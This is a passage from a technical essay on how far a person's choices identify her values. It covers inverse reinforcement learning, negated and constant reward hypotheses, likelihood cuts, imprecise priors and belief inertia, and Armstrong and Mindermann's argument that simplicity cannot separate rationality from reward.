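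Even a person who plans sensibly at every moment can mislead an observer about whether a value is positive or negative. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who divide a reward t steps away by 1 + t, a form of *hyperbolic discounting*, instead of multiplying it by γ for each step of delay. In the paper's example, a woman values buying a gym membership at −1, exercising at −16 and enjoying the benefits at 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home, which is worth 0.

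Someone buys a membership and never uses it. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting and knows that going home is worth 0 must conclude that buying the membership is worth at least 0, although it is really a cost. Knowing how the person discounts doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate show that when people don't discount in the ordinary way, their behavior generally doesn't reveal enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

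### How negations return in a new environment

The guarantees for Boltzmann-rational people hold in the environment where the observer watched them. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons. The left button opens the first room, the right button opens the second, and the episode ends after she visits the room. With β = 1, she presses left 73% of the time, so left must be worth 1 more than right in total. Let b be how much more she likes pressing left than right, apart from the rooms, and r how much more she likes the first room than the second. Ignoring discounting, her behavior shows only that b + r = 1.

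Now an agent has to press a button for her in a building where the wires are crossed, so that the left button opens the second room. Left is then better by b − r:

| Hypothesis | b | r | Advantage of left, original wiring | Advantage of left, crossed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the button | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| She likes the room | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| She likes both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

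All three hypotheses explain her behavior perfectly. In the new building, the first two are negations of each other and the third is constant.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is true in general. Whatever the person's behavior, and for each of the three models in their 2024 paper, changing the transition probabilities of a single state is enough for the rewards that fit the old behavior to include pairs that are as far apart as possible in the new environment, or arbitrarily close to it. The same happens if the discount rate changes, unless the person's actions never affect what happens next. To measure how far apart two rewards are, they remove all differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, scale both rewards to length 1 and halve the distance between them. Two rewards at the maximum distance of 1 therefore point in opposite directions and rank all policies in reverse.

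This is a worst-case result, and some of the reward functions behind it are strange. For instance, they may assign a huge reward to a transition that never happened because it was impossible. A designer could reasonably exclude them as implausible, but the behavior itself does not rule them out.

The observer can solve the button problem by watching the person in both buildings. Her choices in the second reveal b − r, which together with b + r = 1 determines b and r. A different discount rate would also work. If she gave the next step only half as much weight, left would be better by b + r/2.

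Cao and colleagues prove a general version for their model. Two environments, with transition probabilities T and T̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃, are *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃·Σ T̃(s′|s, a)·w̃(s′) for every s and a

can hold only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that behavior in one of the environments can't reveal. The condition means that no such change escapes notice in both, apart from adding a constant. If it holds, observing the same reward at work in both environments identifies that reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh needed many more environments because an optimal person's choices show only which option is better, and not by how much.

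The environments should differ substantially. If the wires were crossed only 1% of the time, left would be better by b + 0.98r in the second building. The observer would have to infer r from a difference of 0.02r, so an error of 0.01 in one of the measured advantages would cause an error of 0.5 in r. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their equations must be well conditioned to be useful with estimated probabilities.

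The theorem also assumes that an action in a given state has the same reward in both environments. This fails if the person cares about what the action leads to, a possibility Skalse and Abate allow. For example, pressing left might please her only when it opens the first room. Her behavior in two buildings may then not be enough to determine what she would want in a third.

One environment can be enough if the designer knows more about the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that pressing a button has no value in itself. Then b = 0 and r = 1. Cao and colleagues show that, in environments without chance, such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the person could have gone to either one from the same state.

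A deadline can also help identify the reward, because a person with little time left gives less weight to the future, much as if her discount rate had changed. Suppose the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows the final payoff, and each action always has the same result in a given state. If the person can also stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant by watching her over d + 1 steps.

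The remaining constant is harmless only if it is also added to the steps after shutdown. If the designer counts every step after shutdown as 0 and adds 1 to the reward of every other step, running longer looks better than it is. Subtracting 1 instead makes running longer look worse than it is.

### Picking one reward or shrinking the set

Many methods leave degenerate hypotheses in the feasible set but select a single reward that is not degenerate. Ng and Russell's rule selects the reward that makes the person's choices look most deliberate. It does this by maximizing the sum, over all states, of the gap in long-run value between her action and the best alternative, minus a penalty for the size of the rewards.

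The penalty favors *sparse* rewards, which are zero in most states. Sparsity is an attractive assumption because people often have only a few goals. But the sparsest reward is zero everywhere, and the method began to return it when Amin and Singh raised the penalty's weight to about 1 in their maze experiments. They used a weight of 0.5 for their main results.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, estimate the feasible set from recorded behavior and prove that the expert is close to optimal under every reward in their estimate. The zero reward stays in the set however strict the tolerance, because every policy is optimal under it. To avoid it, they pick the reward under which the expert most outperforms a policy known to be poor, such as choosing at random.

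In the running example, suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the expert always picks A. Kim and colleagues' method gives 0 to actions that never occur in the data, so B and C get 0, and the gap is largest when A gets 1. The result is the degenerate reward for copying the expert, although it isn't constant.

Picking one member also defeats the purpose of a worst-case rule, because an agent that maximizes the selected reward has no protection if another member of the set is correct. A maximin agent instead needs a reason to remove hypotheses from the set.

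Kim and colleagues offer one in the form of strict comparisons. If a judge finds one course of action clearly better than another, the designer can require its total reward to be higher by at least a margin δ. This removes every constant, and every reward that reverses the comparison. The effect on maximin depends on which options the judge compares. Take the nine functions that give B the value 0 and A and C the values −1, 0 or 1:

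| Requirement | Functions left | Worst case of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is a best option | 5 | 0 | A and B tie |
| A is a best option and beats C by at least 1 | 3 | 0 | A and B tie |
| A is a best option and beats B by at least 1 | 3 | 1 | A |

Both comparisons exclude the constant hypothesis, but only the comparison with the baseline gives the agent a reason to act. After the comparison with C, the set still contains a function that gives both A and B the value 0.

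The designer could likewise require a minimum gap to a poor policy. If that policy is random choice among the three options, a minimum gap of 1/3 excludes the constant function but leaves A and B tied. A minimum gap of 2/3 leaves two functions, both of which favor A over B. The result therefore depends on the size of the minimum gap, which is meaningful only because the rewards have a fixed range.

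Judges who disagree create the opposite problem. If one prefers the first option and another prefers the second, the reward with the smallest error treats the two as equal, which again favors the zero reward. Kim and colleagues therefore allow some slack in ordinary comparisons and keep the strict margin for judges who also report how strong their preference is.

The experiments used random environments with 10 states and two actions, where the first action always had reward 1.0 and the second 0.9. There were 200 trials for each amount of data, and the error was how far the best policy for the estimated reward differed from the truly best policy. Adding comparisons to the recorded behavior reduced this error, and comparisons that included a strength reduced it further.

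This supports using margins against degenerate rewards, though the test was easy. The best policy was to take the first action everywhere, and the agent acted in the same environment where the expert was observed, so a reward for copying the optimal expert would have been enough to solve the task.

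## How many observations does it take to exclude a negated or constant hypothesis?

When a person's choices are noisy, no finite number of them rules out a hypothesis completely. Each choice only makes some hypotheses less likely relative to others. Suppose a person chooses between X and Y, and the hypothesis u gives X the value 1 and Y the value 0. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks X 73.1% of the time under u, 26.9% under −u and 50% under a constant hypothesis.

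Let Y be the baseline, with value 0 under every hypothesis. A maximin agent that admits all three hypotheses picks Y. If the evidence excludes −u, X and Y tie, because the constant hypothesis still gives X the value 0. The agent has a reason to pick X only once the evidence also excludes the constant hypothesis.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly uses comparisons like this as evidence. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such feedback is much easier to provide than demonstrations, and that people often don't demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine.

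Suppose the person makes ten comparisons and picks X seven times. Each choice of X is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under u as under −u, and each choice of Y is e times as likely under −u as under u. The three choices of Y cancel three choices of X, which leaves a likelihood ratio of e⁴ ≈ 55 in favor of u. For u against the constant, each choice of X multiplies the ratio by 0.731/0.5 = 1.46 and each choice of Y multiplies it by 0.54. The ratio is then 1.46⁷ × 0.54³ ≈ 2.2, which is only weak evidence against the constant.

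Multiplying the ratios assumes that the choices are independent once we know the person's values. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption for choices in a multi-step environment. The assumption fails if, for example, she answers five questions and then repeats her answers from memory. Eight choices of X out of ten then give a ratio of only e³ ≈ 20 against −u, although the formula gives e⁶ ≈ 400.

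### The average evidence in one comparison

Logarithms turn the products into sums, so we can calculate the average evidence each comparison adds. If u is true, the choice is X with probability 0.731 and Y with probability 0.269. A choice of X adds 1 to the logarithm of the ratio between u and −u, and a choice of Y subtracts 1, so the average gain is 0.46 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Against the constant, a choice of X adds 0.38 and a choice of Y subtracts 0.62, for an average gain of 0.11 nats.

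A likelihood ratio of 20 corresponds to ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, so it takes an average of about 7 comparisons to reach that ratio against −u and about 27 to reach it against the constant hypothesis.

The number depends strongly on the gap in value between the options, multiplied by β:

| β × gap | Comparisons for a factor of 20 against −u | Against the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 99 |
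| 1 | 6.5 | 27 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

When the gap is small, excluding the constant takes about four times as many comparisons as excluding −u. If b is β times the gap, the person picks X with probability of about 1/2 + b/4 under u and 1/2 − b/4 under −u. The constant predicts 1/2, which is half as far from the true probability as −u's prediction. The average evidence per comparison grows with the square of that distance, so it is about b²/2 against −u and b²/8 against the constant.

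When the gap is large, a single choice can exclude −u. Excluding the constant hypothesis always takes at least five choices, because it gives every choice a probability of 1/2, so each choice can lower its relative likelihood by at most a factor of two.

Asking about extreme outcomes quickly refutes a hypothesis that is constant over everything, but like the endpoint condition, it does not exclude hypotheses that are constant only over the agent's real options. To exclude these hypotheses, the designer has to ask about those options, and if the differences between them are small, the first row of the table applies.

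### Where to draw the line

The usual way to turn likelihoods into a set is a *relative-likelihood cut*. It keeps a hypothesis h if

L(h) / (the highest likelihood of any hypothesis) ≥ α,

where L(h) is the likelihood of h and α is a threshold between 0 and 1. With α = 1/20, the cut drops every hypothesis that predicts the data more than 20 times worse than the best one. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, who trace the idea to a 1962 paper by the statistician Allan Birnbaum, use it to choose which trained models to take seriously. Its attraction for them is that it needs no prior probabilities.

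An average can hide a lot of luck, so it is worth calculating how often u actually beats each rival by a factor of 20 when u is true:

| Comparisons | u beats −u by a factor of 20 | u beats the constant by a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 4% |
| 20 | 94% | 34% |
| 30 | 98% | 58% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 95% |

After ten comparisons, seven choices of X are enough to exclude −u, but excluding the constant takes all ten. To be about 95% sure of excluding the rival hypothesis, a designer needs a little over 20 comparisons for −u and 100 for the constant.

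The cut can also exclude the true hypothesis. After a fixed number of comparisons, the chance that the data are at least 20 times as likely under a given wrong hypothesis as under the true one is at most 1 in 20. The ratio of these two likelihoods has an average of 1 when the true hypothesis generates the data, and a positive quantity with an average of 1 can't reach 20 more than a twentieth of the time.

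Löhr and colleagues illustrate the danger of a strict threshold with ten tosses of a fair coin that land heads six times. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6, and a cut at α = 0.9 excludes the true value of 0.5 because its relative likelihood is 0.82. Applied to choices, the same cut would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that an indifferent person has a preference. A lower α makes such mistakes rarer but leaves a larger set of hypotheses.

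The risk of excluding the true hypothesis grows when the hypotheses have many adjustable numbers, because the best-fitting one can then fit the noise. By *Wilks' theorem*, in large samples, −2 times the logarithm of the true hypothesis's relative likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each adjustable number. A cutoff of 1/20 therefore excludes the true hypothesis about 1.4% of the time with one adjustable number, 5% with two and 82% with ten. To reduce the 82% to 5%, the designer has to raise the factor from 20 to more than 9,000. A reward function over many states has far more than ten adjustable numbers, so excluding every hypothesis that is 20 times worse than the best fit isn't safe.

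*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., 2026) combines the cut with worst-case choice over the remaining probabilities. At α = 1 only the best-fitting prediction remains, and as α approaches 0 the agent guards against every possible outcome whatever the data. For values in between, the set of remaining probabilities shrinks as evidence accumulates. For repeated choices, the paper's formula keeps every choice probability whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed frequency is at most ln(1/α) divided by the number of observations. At α = 0.05, if the person keeps picking X 70% of the time, a probability of 1/2 is excluded after 37 comparisons.

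### When the strength of the preference is unknown

So far the only negation in the set has been −u, at full strength. A designer who doesn't know how strongly the person cares should include θ·u for every number θ, where θ = 1 is u, θ = 0 is the constant and negative values are negations of varying strength. If β is known to be positive, the sign of θ gives the direction of her preference.

After seven choices of X out of ten, the best-fitting θ is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A cutoff at 1/20 of the best fit's likelihood excludes −u, which fits 56 times worse, but not −0.5u, which fits only 8 times worse. Values of θ from about −0.75 to 2.85 remain.

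Excluding −u achieves nothing if the remaining hypotheses are then rescaled to a common range, because rescaling turns −0.5u and every other negative strength back into −u. A designer who checked only −u would still report that the data had ruled out the reversed hypothesis. Under minimax regret, for example, the agent picks X with probability 79% before rescaling, since the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, and with probability 50% afterward.

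If the designer instead rescales every hypothesis to the same range first and then applies the likelihoods with β = 1, weak negations never appear and the cut does remove −u. This order is correct only if the designer knows that the person's choices are as reliable as β = 1 implies. If they are less reliable, the procedure overstates the evidence.

Without that knowledge, the direction of her preference is settled only when the cut excludes θ = 0, the constant hypothesis. The likelihood has a single peak and falls steadily on both sides of it, so the strengths that survive the cut form an interval. If that interval contains the best-fitting positive value and any negative value, it must also contain 0. Even a designer who is only worried about negations therefore needs to check whether the constant hypothesis has been excluded.

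With an unknown strength, the chance of excluding 0 when u is true is 20% after 10 comparisons, 34% after 20, 58% after 30 and 99% after 100. The 20% is higher than the 4% in the table because the comparison is now with the best-fitting strength instead of θ = 1, and nine choices of X are enough. Even so, with ten comparisons the designer can settle the sign only 20% of the time, although they could exclude −u 73% of the time.

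### Starting from a range of probabilities

An agent can lower a hypothesis's probability instead of dropping it. Bajgar and colleagues do this by starting with a single prior distribution over reward functions and updating it with Bayes' rule. If the only hypotheses are u and −u, the odds of u against −u after the observations are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

A designer who can't justify a single prior may use a credal set in which the probability of u ranges over an interval. If u has probability q and −u has probability 1 − q, X has expected value 2q − 1 and Y has expected value 0. X does worst at the lowest q in the interval, so a maximin agent picks X only if the whole interval lies above 1/2.

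Suppose the interval for the probability of u starts as [0.01, 0.99]. At the lower end, the odds of u are 1 to 99, so it takes a likelihood ratio above 99 to raise that end past 1/2. Seven choices of X out of ten move the interval to [0.36, 0.9998], and the agent still picks Y. Eight out of ten raise the lower end to 0.80, which is enough. On average, the agent needs about ten comparisons.

Constants do less harm here than under a cut, because they don't affect which option each distribution favors. The agent picks X as soon as every distribution in the set gives u more probability than −u, provided that each gives u a probability above some fixed positive number. It doesn't need another twenty comparisons to refute the constant.

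### Priors that never narrow

If a designer who wants to assume nothing lets the probability q of u be anything from 0 to 1, no evidence can move the agent from the baseline. The distribution with q = 0 stays at 0 whatever the agent observes, so the interval stays at [0, 1].

*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) shows that evidence doesn't narrow a prior interval of (0, 1), even though the interval leaves out the endpoints. Its example is an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth are. Each green marble drawn multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten, but for any posterior probability between 0 and 1, some prior in the interval leads to it. The interval is therefore still (0, 1) after four billion green marbles. The same holds for u and −u. If the data favor u by a factor of a billion, a prior that favored −u by a factor of a trillion leads to a posterior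 that still favors −u by a factor of a thousand.

Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. It matters because several of them have held that a person with no evidence about a claim should spread her credence over the whole of [0, 1]. Rinard lists James Joyce and Peter Walley among them, and notes that Joyce had pointed out the problem with learning. Walley had proved a very general version of it. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) summarizes his result as showing that completely vacuous beliefs stay vacuous whatever the type and amount of data.

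Walley's own remedy was *near-ignorance*, a set of priors that is vacuous about some questions but not all. In the best-known version, the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, the probability that the person picks X next time initially ranges from 0 to 1. After she has picked X k times out of n, the range is k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s), where s is a number the designer chooses. With s = 2 and seven choices of X out of ten, the range is 0.58 to 0.75, so this agent does learn to predict her choices.

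But a designer observes people's values only through their choices, and Piatti and colleagues prove that someone who starts from near-ignorance can fail to learn about anything hidden. Their example is a medical test with known error rates, where the doctor sees the results but never the patients' true health. A similar problem occurs if a designer sees one noisy choice from each of many people and wants to know how many hold u and how many hold −u. Near-ignorance includes priors that assign almost all their probability to everyone holding −u. If every choice of X could be a mistake, then under those priors any number of them can be explained as mistakes. Piatti and colleagues show that this problem can arise with even a tiny error rate. It would disappear if choices were perfectly reliable, because a single X would then refute the claim that everyone holds −u.

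Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia isn't confined to isolated cases. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make a person's beliefs depend on whether she became aware of a possibility before or after she got the evidence. That would be awkward for a designer who adds hypotheses to the list as they come to mind. But Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences doesn't have the problem, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to solve it with constraints on the credal set as a whole.

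For a choice between u and −u, the simplest solution is to exclude extreme priors, and Rinard gives an independent reason to do so. Suppose one urn contains a million marbles, all green except one, and you know nothing about the marbles in a second urn. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second, so no distribution in your set should assign a probability of 0.999999 or more to drawing green from the second.

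Any such bound restores learning. Rinard mentions [0.00001, 0.99999] as a range that accurately describes near-total ignorance about the second urn. If the probability of u has that range, the agent needs a likelihood ratio above 99,999, which takes about 25 comparisons on average, compared with ten for the narrower range of [0.01, 0.99]. Rinard's worry that any exact endpoint is arbitrary is fair, but here making the lower endpoint a thousand times smaller adds only about 15 comparisons.

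### Discarding priors that predicted badly

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, offer another remedy, which works even if the set starts at [0, 1]. Their agent applies a relative-likelihood cut to the priors. After each observation, it calculates how probable each prior made the data, discards the priors whose likelihood is below α times the highest, and updates the rest by Bayes' rule.

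Under a prior that gives u probability q, the data have likelihood q·L(u) + (1 − q)·L(−u). After seven choices of X out of ten, this likelihood is highest at q = 1, and with α = 1/20 the agent discards every prior with q below 0.032. Updating the remaining priors gives probabilities for u from 0.65 to 1. These are all above 1/2, so the agent picks X. If it had kept every prior in [0, 1], it would have continued to pick Y forever.

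In general the agent needs a likelihood ratio above 2/α − 1. For α = 1/20 this threshold is 39, and exceeding it takes about eight comparisons on average. The threshold is higher than the ratio of 20 needed to drop −u directly, because the agent also keeps mixed priors that give −u a high but not extreme probability.

The agent tests the full set of priors each time, so a discarded prior can return. If the person chooses X seven times out of ten and then chooses Y four times, she has chosen X seven times out of fourteen, and both hypotheses explain the data equally well. All the priors then return, and the range is [0, 1] again.

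Epstein and Schneider also allow for influences that change from one observation to the next in ways the agent can't learn. In their example, someone draws one ball from each of a series of urns, each holding five balls. A coin toss at the start decides the color of one ball, which is the same in every urn. Between draws, somebody replaces the other four however they like, as long as at least one is black and at least one is white. The fixed ball is like a person's values, and the other four are like her moods and circumstances.

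The agent knows that the fixed ball was equally likely to be black or white. After five draws, three of them black, an agent with α = 0.1 puts the probability that the fixed ball is black anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. With α = 0.001, the range widens between the fifth and the twentieth draw if 60% of the balls continue to be black, because a longer series has more possible explanations, and it narrows only later. The counts of 7 and 27 comparisons are based on a constant gap and β, so they are too low for a person whose choices depend on such changing influences.

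Heyen (2014) objects that discarding priors after seeing the data can make an agent that dislikes ambiguity favor the more ambiguous option. He shows that, under common conditions, Epstein and Schneider's agent prefers a bet on an urn it knows little about to the same bet on an urn with known odds.

The choice between u and −u has the same flaw if the threshold α is strict. Suppose one agent knows that a fair coin toss determined whether u or −u is correct, while another starts with the range [0, 1] for the probability of u. After seven choices of X out of ten, the first agent gives u a probability of 0.982. If α is above about 0.51, the second agent's lowest probability for u exceeds 0.982, so it is more confident than the first despite starting with less information. At α = 1, the second agent would be certain of u after a single choice. At α = 1/20, its lowest probability is 0.65 and the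 flaw doesn't appear, which is a reason to set the threshold low.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014) point out in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that fading priors out gradually, instead of cutting them off at some value of α, may amount to using a single distribution over everything. The agent would then be back to making ordinary Bayesian decisions.

### Committing to a policy in advance

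An agent can benefit from evidence without excluding anything if it chooses its whole policy beforehand, including how it will respond to what it sees. The proposal for a low-impact AI from the discussion of shutdown guarantees includes an example. There are two utility functions, v₁ and v₂, and three outcomes:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 5 | 0 | 3 |
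| v₂ | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Without further information, a maximin agent picks the third outcome, which guarantees 3. Suppose the agent will see a signal that points to the correct function 75% of the time. If it picks the first outcome when the signal points to v₁ and the second when it points to v₂, its expected value is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either function. The agent therefore prefers to follow the signal. It needs to know the probability of each signal under each function, but it doesn't need a prior over the two functions.

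The same method works for an exact negation. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 10, 0 and −5 under u, and a signal correctly indicates whether u or −u is correct 75% of the time. An agent that picks A when the signal points to u and C when it points to −u gets 6.25 on average if u is correct and 1.25 if −u is correct. It therefore guarantees an average of 1.25, while no policy that ignores the signal can guarantee more than 0. The agent can raise this to 2.5 under both hypotheses by flipping a coin between A and B when the signal points to u, and still picking C when it points to −u, because it then loses less when the signal wrongly points to u.

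If the agent decides again after the signal arrives, both hypotheses are still in the set. When the signal points to u, A therefore has a worst case of −10, and the agent picks B. It also picks B after the other signal, so the whole gain disappears.

Grünwald and Halpern explain this kind of inconsistency with two games against an opponent who picks the worst distribution in the set. An agent that commits in advance is playing the first game, in which the opponent has to choose before the signal arrives. The agent can then exploit the fact that a fixed hypothesis makes some signals more likely than others. An agent that decides again after the signal is playing the second game, in which the opponent chooses after seeing the signal and can always pick the hypothesis that the signal is evidence against. The first game better describes a person whose values don't depend on the signal.

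They also show that the two games lead to the same decision if the set is *rectangular*, which roughly means that it contains every combination of a permitted probability for the signals with a permitted belief after each signal. Requiring this would make the agent consistent, but only by making it plan to stay at the baseline from the start. The set would then include a distribution under which −u is correct whenever the signal points to u, and u is correct whenever it points to −u, so following the signal would be the worst thing to do under that distribution.

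Advance commitment also reduces safety. The low-impact proposal's guarantee is only as good as the AI's information, but evidence the AI already has when it chooses its policy can't serve as a future signal about values. The more the designers tell it beforehand, the less it can learn from such signals.

An agent can get most of the gain without committing to a policy in advance if it drops hypotheses by relative likelihood. Suppose the signal consists of ten comparisons, each right 73.1% of the time. One agent commits in advance to following the majority. It flips a coin between A and B if the majority favors u, picks C if the majority favors −u, and picks B if there is a tie. This guarantees an expected value of about 4.3. Another agent decides after seeing the comparisons, and drops a hypothesis only when the other fits 20 times better. It picks A if only u is left, C if only −u is left,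 and B if both are. Its expected value is at least 3.6 whether u or −u is correct.

Both agents still have trouble if the set also contains the constant hypothesis 0. No commitment can then guarantee more than 0, and following the majority only ties with staying at B. The lexicographic tie-break solves this for the agent that commits, because its policy is worth 4.3 under u and −u while B is worth 0. The agent that decides afterwards must either apply the tie-break to the remaining hypotheses or wait for the about twenty extra comparisons needed to exclude the constant.

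## What if the person's rationality is itself unknown?

The last section assumed that the person tends to pick what is better for her. With β = 1, seven choices of X out of ten were about 55 times as likely under u as under −u. If the designer also allows β = −1, which describes someone who tends to pick what is worse for her, there are four explanations to compare:

| Explanation | Probability of choosing X | Likelihood relative to the best explanation |
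|---|---|---|
| She values u and β = 1 | 73.1% | 1 |
| She values −u and β = −1 | 73.1% | 1 |
| She values −u and β = 1 | 26.9% | 1/55 |
| She values u and β = −1 | 26.9% | 1/55 |

As the first section showed, the first two explanations predict every choice equally well, so their likelihood ratio stays at 1 no matter how long the designer watches her. A relative-likelihood cut therefore never drops −u, and a maximin agent stays at the baseline Y. The data can still exclude the constant hypothesis, which predicts an even split for every β.

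An agent that uses probabilities can learn more. Suppose u has prior probability q, and β is negative with probability p, independently of what the person values. If she keeps picking X 73.1% of the time, the odds of u against −u approach q(1 − p) to (1 − q)p, so u becomes more probable than −u exactly when q is greater than p. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the agent becomes 99% sure of u.

A maximin agent with a credal set needs q to be greater than p under every distribution in the set. A low starting value of q, which only delayed the agent when β was known, can now stop it permanently. If q can be as low as 0.01 and p as high as 0.1, the lowest probability of u never rises above about 8%, and the agent never leaves the baseline.

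People make systematic mistakes, though it is hard to imagine someone who chooses badly in everything. A designer who wants to allow for all of these mistakes needs a broader model than a single number β.

### Any reward can explain any behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person's rationality and biases together as a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for each reward, and a biased planner sometimes returns a different one. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the observer knows the person's policy π, which is what she would do in every situation. A planner p and a reward R explain π if p(R) = π.

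Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner maps that reward to π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π meets this condition.

Suppose her value function is one of the 27 that give A, B and C the values −1, 0 or 1. A planner assigns one of the three choices to each function, so there are 3²⁷ planners, or about 7.6 trillion. Whichever function is correct, exactly a third of the planners make her pick A. If the designer considers all planners equally likely, seeing her pick A therefore leaves the 27 functions exactly as probable as before.

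Watching her in more environments helped Amin and Singh because they assumed she always chose optimally. It doesn't help here, because π already gives her choice in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's argument that claims about what ought to be don't follow from facts alone.

They also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about how badly an agent can do if it knows nothing about the reward. For every policy π the agent might follow,

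the largest regret of π over all rewards ≥ ½ × the largest regret of any policy over all rewards.

A single pair of opposite rewards, R and −R, is enough to prove this. Let R be the reward with the largest possible gap between the values of the best and worst policies, and call this gap D. Under R, the agent's regret is the best policy's value minus the value of the agent's policy. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the agent's regret is the value of its policy under R minus the worst policy's value under R. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

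With options A, B and C, the largest possible regret is 2, so by the theorem the agent risks a regret of at least 1. If the agent can use lotteries, the exact figure is 4/3, because at least one option has a probability of 1/3 or less, and that option may be worth 1 while the others are worth −1. If the agent can't use lotteries, it risks a regret of 2 whatever it picks.

In the published reviews from NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved essentially the same theorem, and that the paper's new contribution was its argument about simplicity.

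### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as *Occam's razor*, usually eliminates results like this. The planner that always returns π seems contrived, so we might expect a prior that favors simple explanations to give it a low probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Under the corresponding prior, each extra bit of length halves the probability.

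They describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward | An agent that maximizes this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | may do anything |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person would do, 0 otherwise | copies the person |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person would do, 0 otherwise | does anything except what she would do |

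All three are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation of her behavior. Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit her behavior is a million bits long. Running that planner on that reward produces π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. If those instructions take 100 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits.

This proof depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as finding a maximum or flipping a sign require only short programs.

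The same assumption gives the result about negated rewards. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that first flips the sign of the reward and then does what p would do, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If p and R explain her behavior, so do −p and −R, and the descriptions of the two pairs differ in length by only a few bits.

A few bits matter to the prior, since a difference of ten bits changes the probability by a factor of about 1,000, but nothing makes the correct pair shorter than its negation. Negating a pair twice gives back the original, so each can be described as the negation of the other. A program that searches for the highest value is about as long as one that searches for the lowest, and a list of pains takes the same space with plus signs as with minus signs.

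For worst-case choice, complexity matters less than which planners the designer admits. If the set of planners contains −p whenever it contains p, and the candidate rewards also come in opposite pairs, then the admitted rewards contain −R whenever they contain R. The baseline is then optimal, as it is for any set with an opposed pair. Excluding hypotheses below a likelihood threshold changes nothing, whatever the threshold, because every planner-reward pair that fits predicts the person's behavior perfectly.

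Allowing for one more possible planner can be enough to stop a person's choice from excluding any value function. Of the nine functions that give B the value 0 and A and C each the value −1, 0 or 1, five remained after a person who always picks a best option had picked A. If she might instead always pick a worst option, the five functions under which A is a worst option remain as well. The two groups share only the constant 0, so together they contain all nine functions.

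### Are sensible explanations more complex?

A sensible pair would match human judgment about what the person wants and where she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that every such pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones (their Conjecture 9). The conjecture affects how a simplicity prior treats the degenerate pairs, but the result about negated rewards doesn't depend on it.

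Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of information about biases. In one experiment they cite, the amount people would pay for goods was affected by the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is for every product and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because under the first two the person never makes a mistake, and under the third she always makes the largest possible one.

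They also argue that her behavior doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. People from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational, and some participants changed their minds about this after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior and haven't found one.

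The version of the paper sent to the reviewers stated the extra complexity as a formal assumption. The reviewer who raised the point about the regret theorem called this assumption strong and unjustified, but found it convincing after Armstrong and Mindermann replied.

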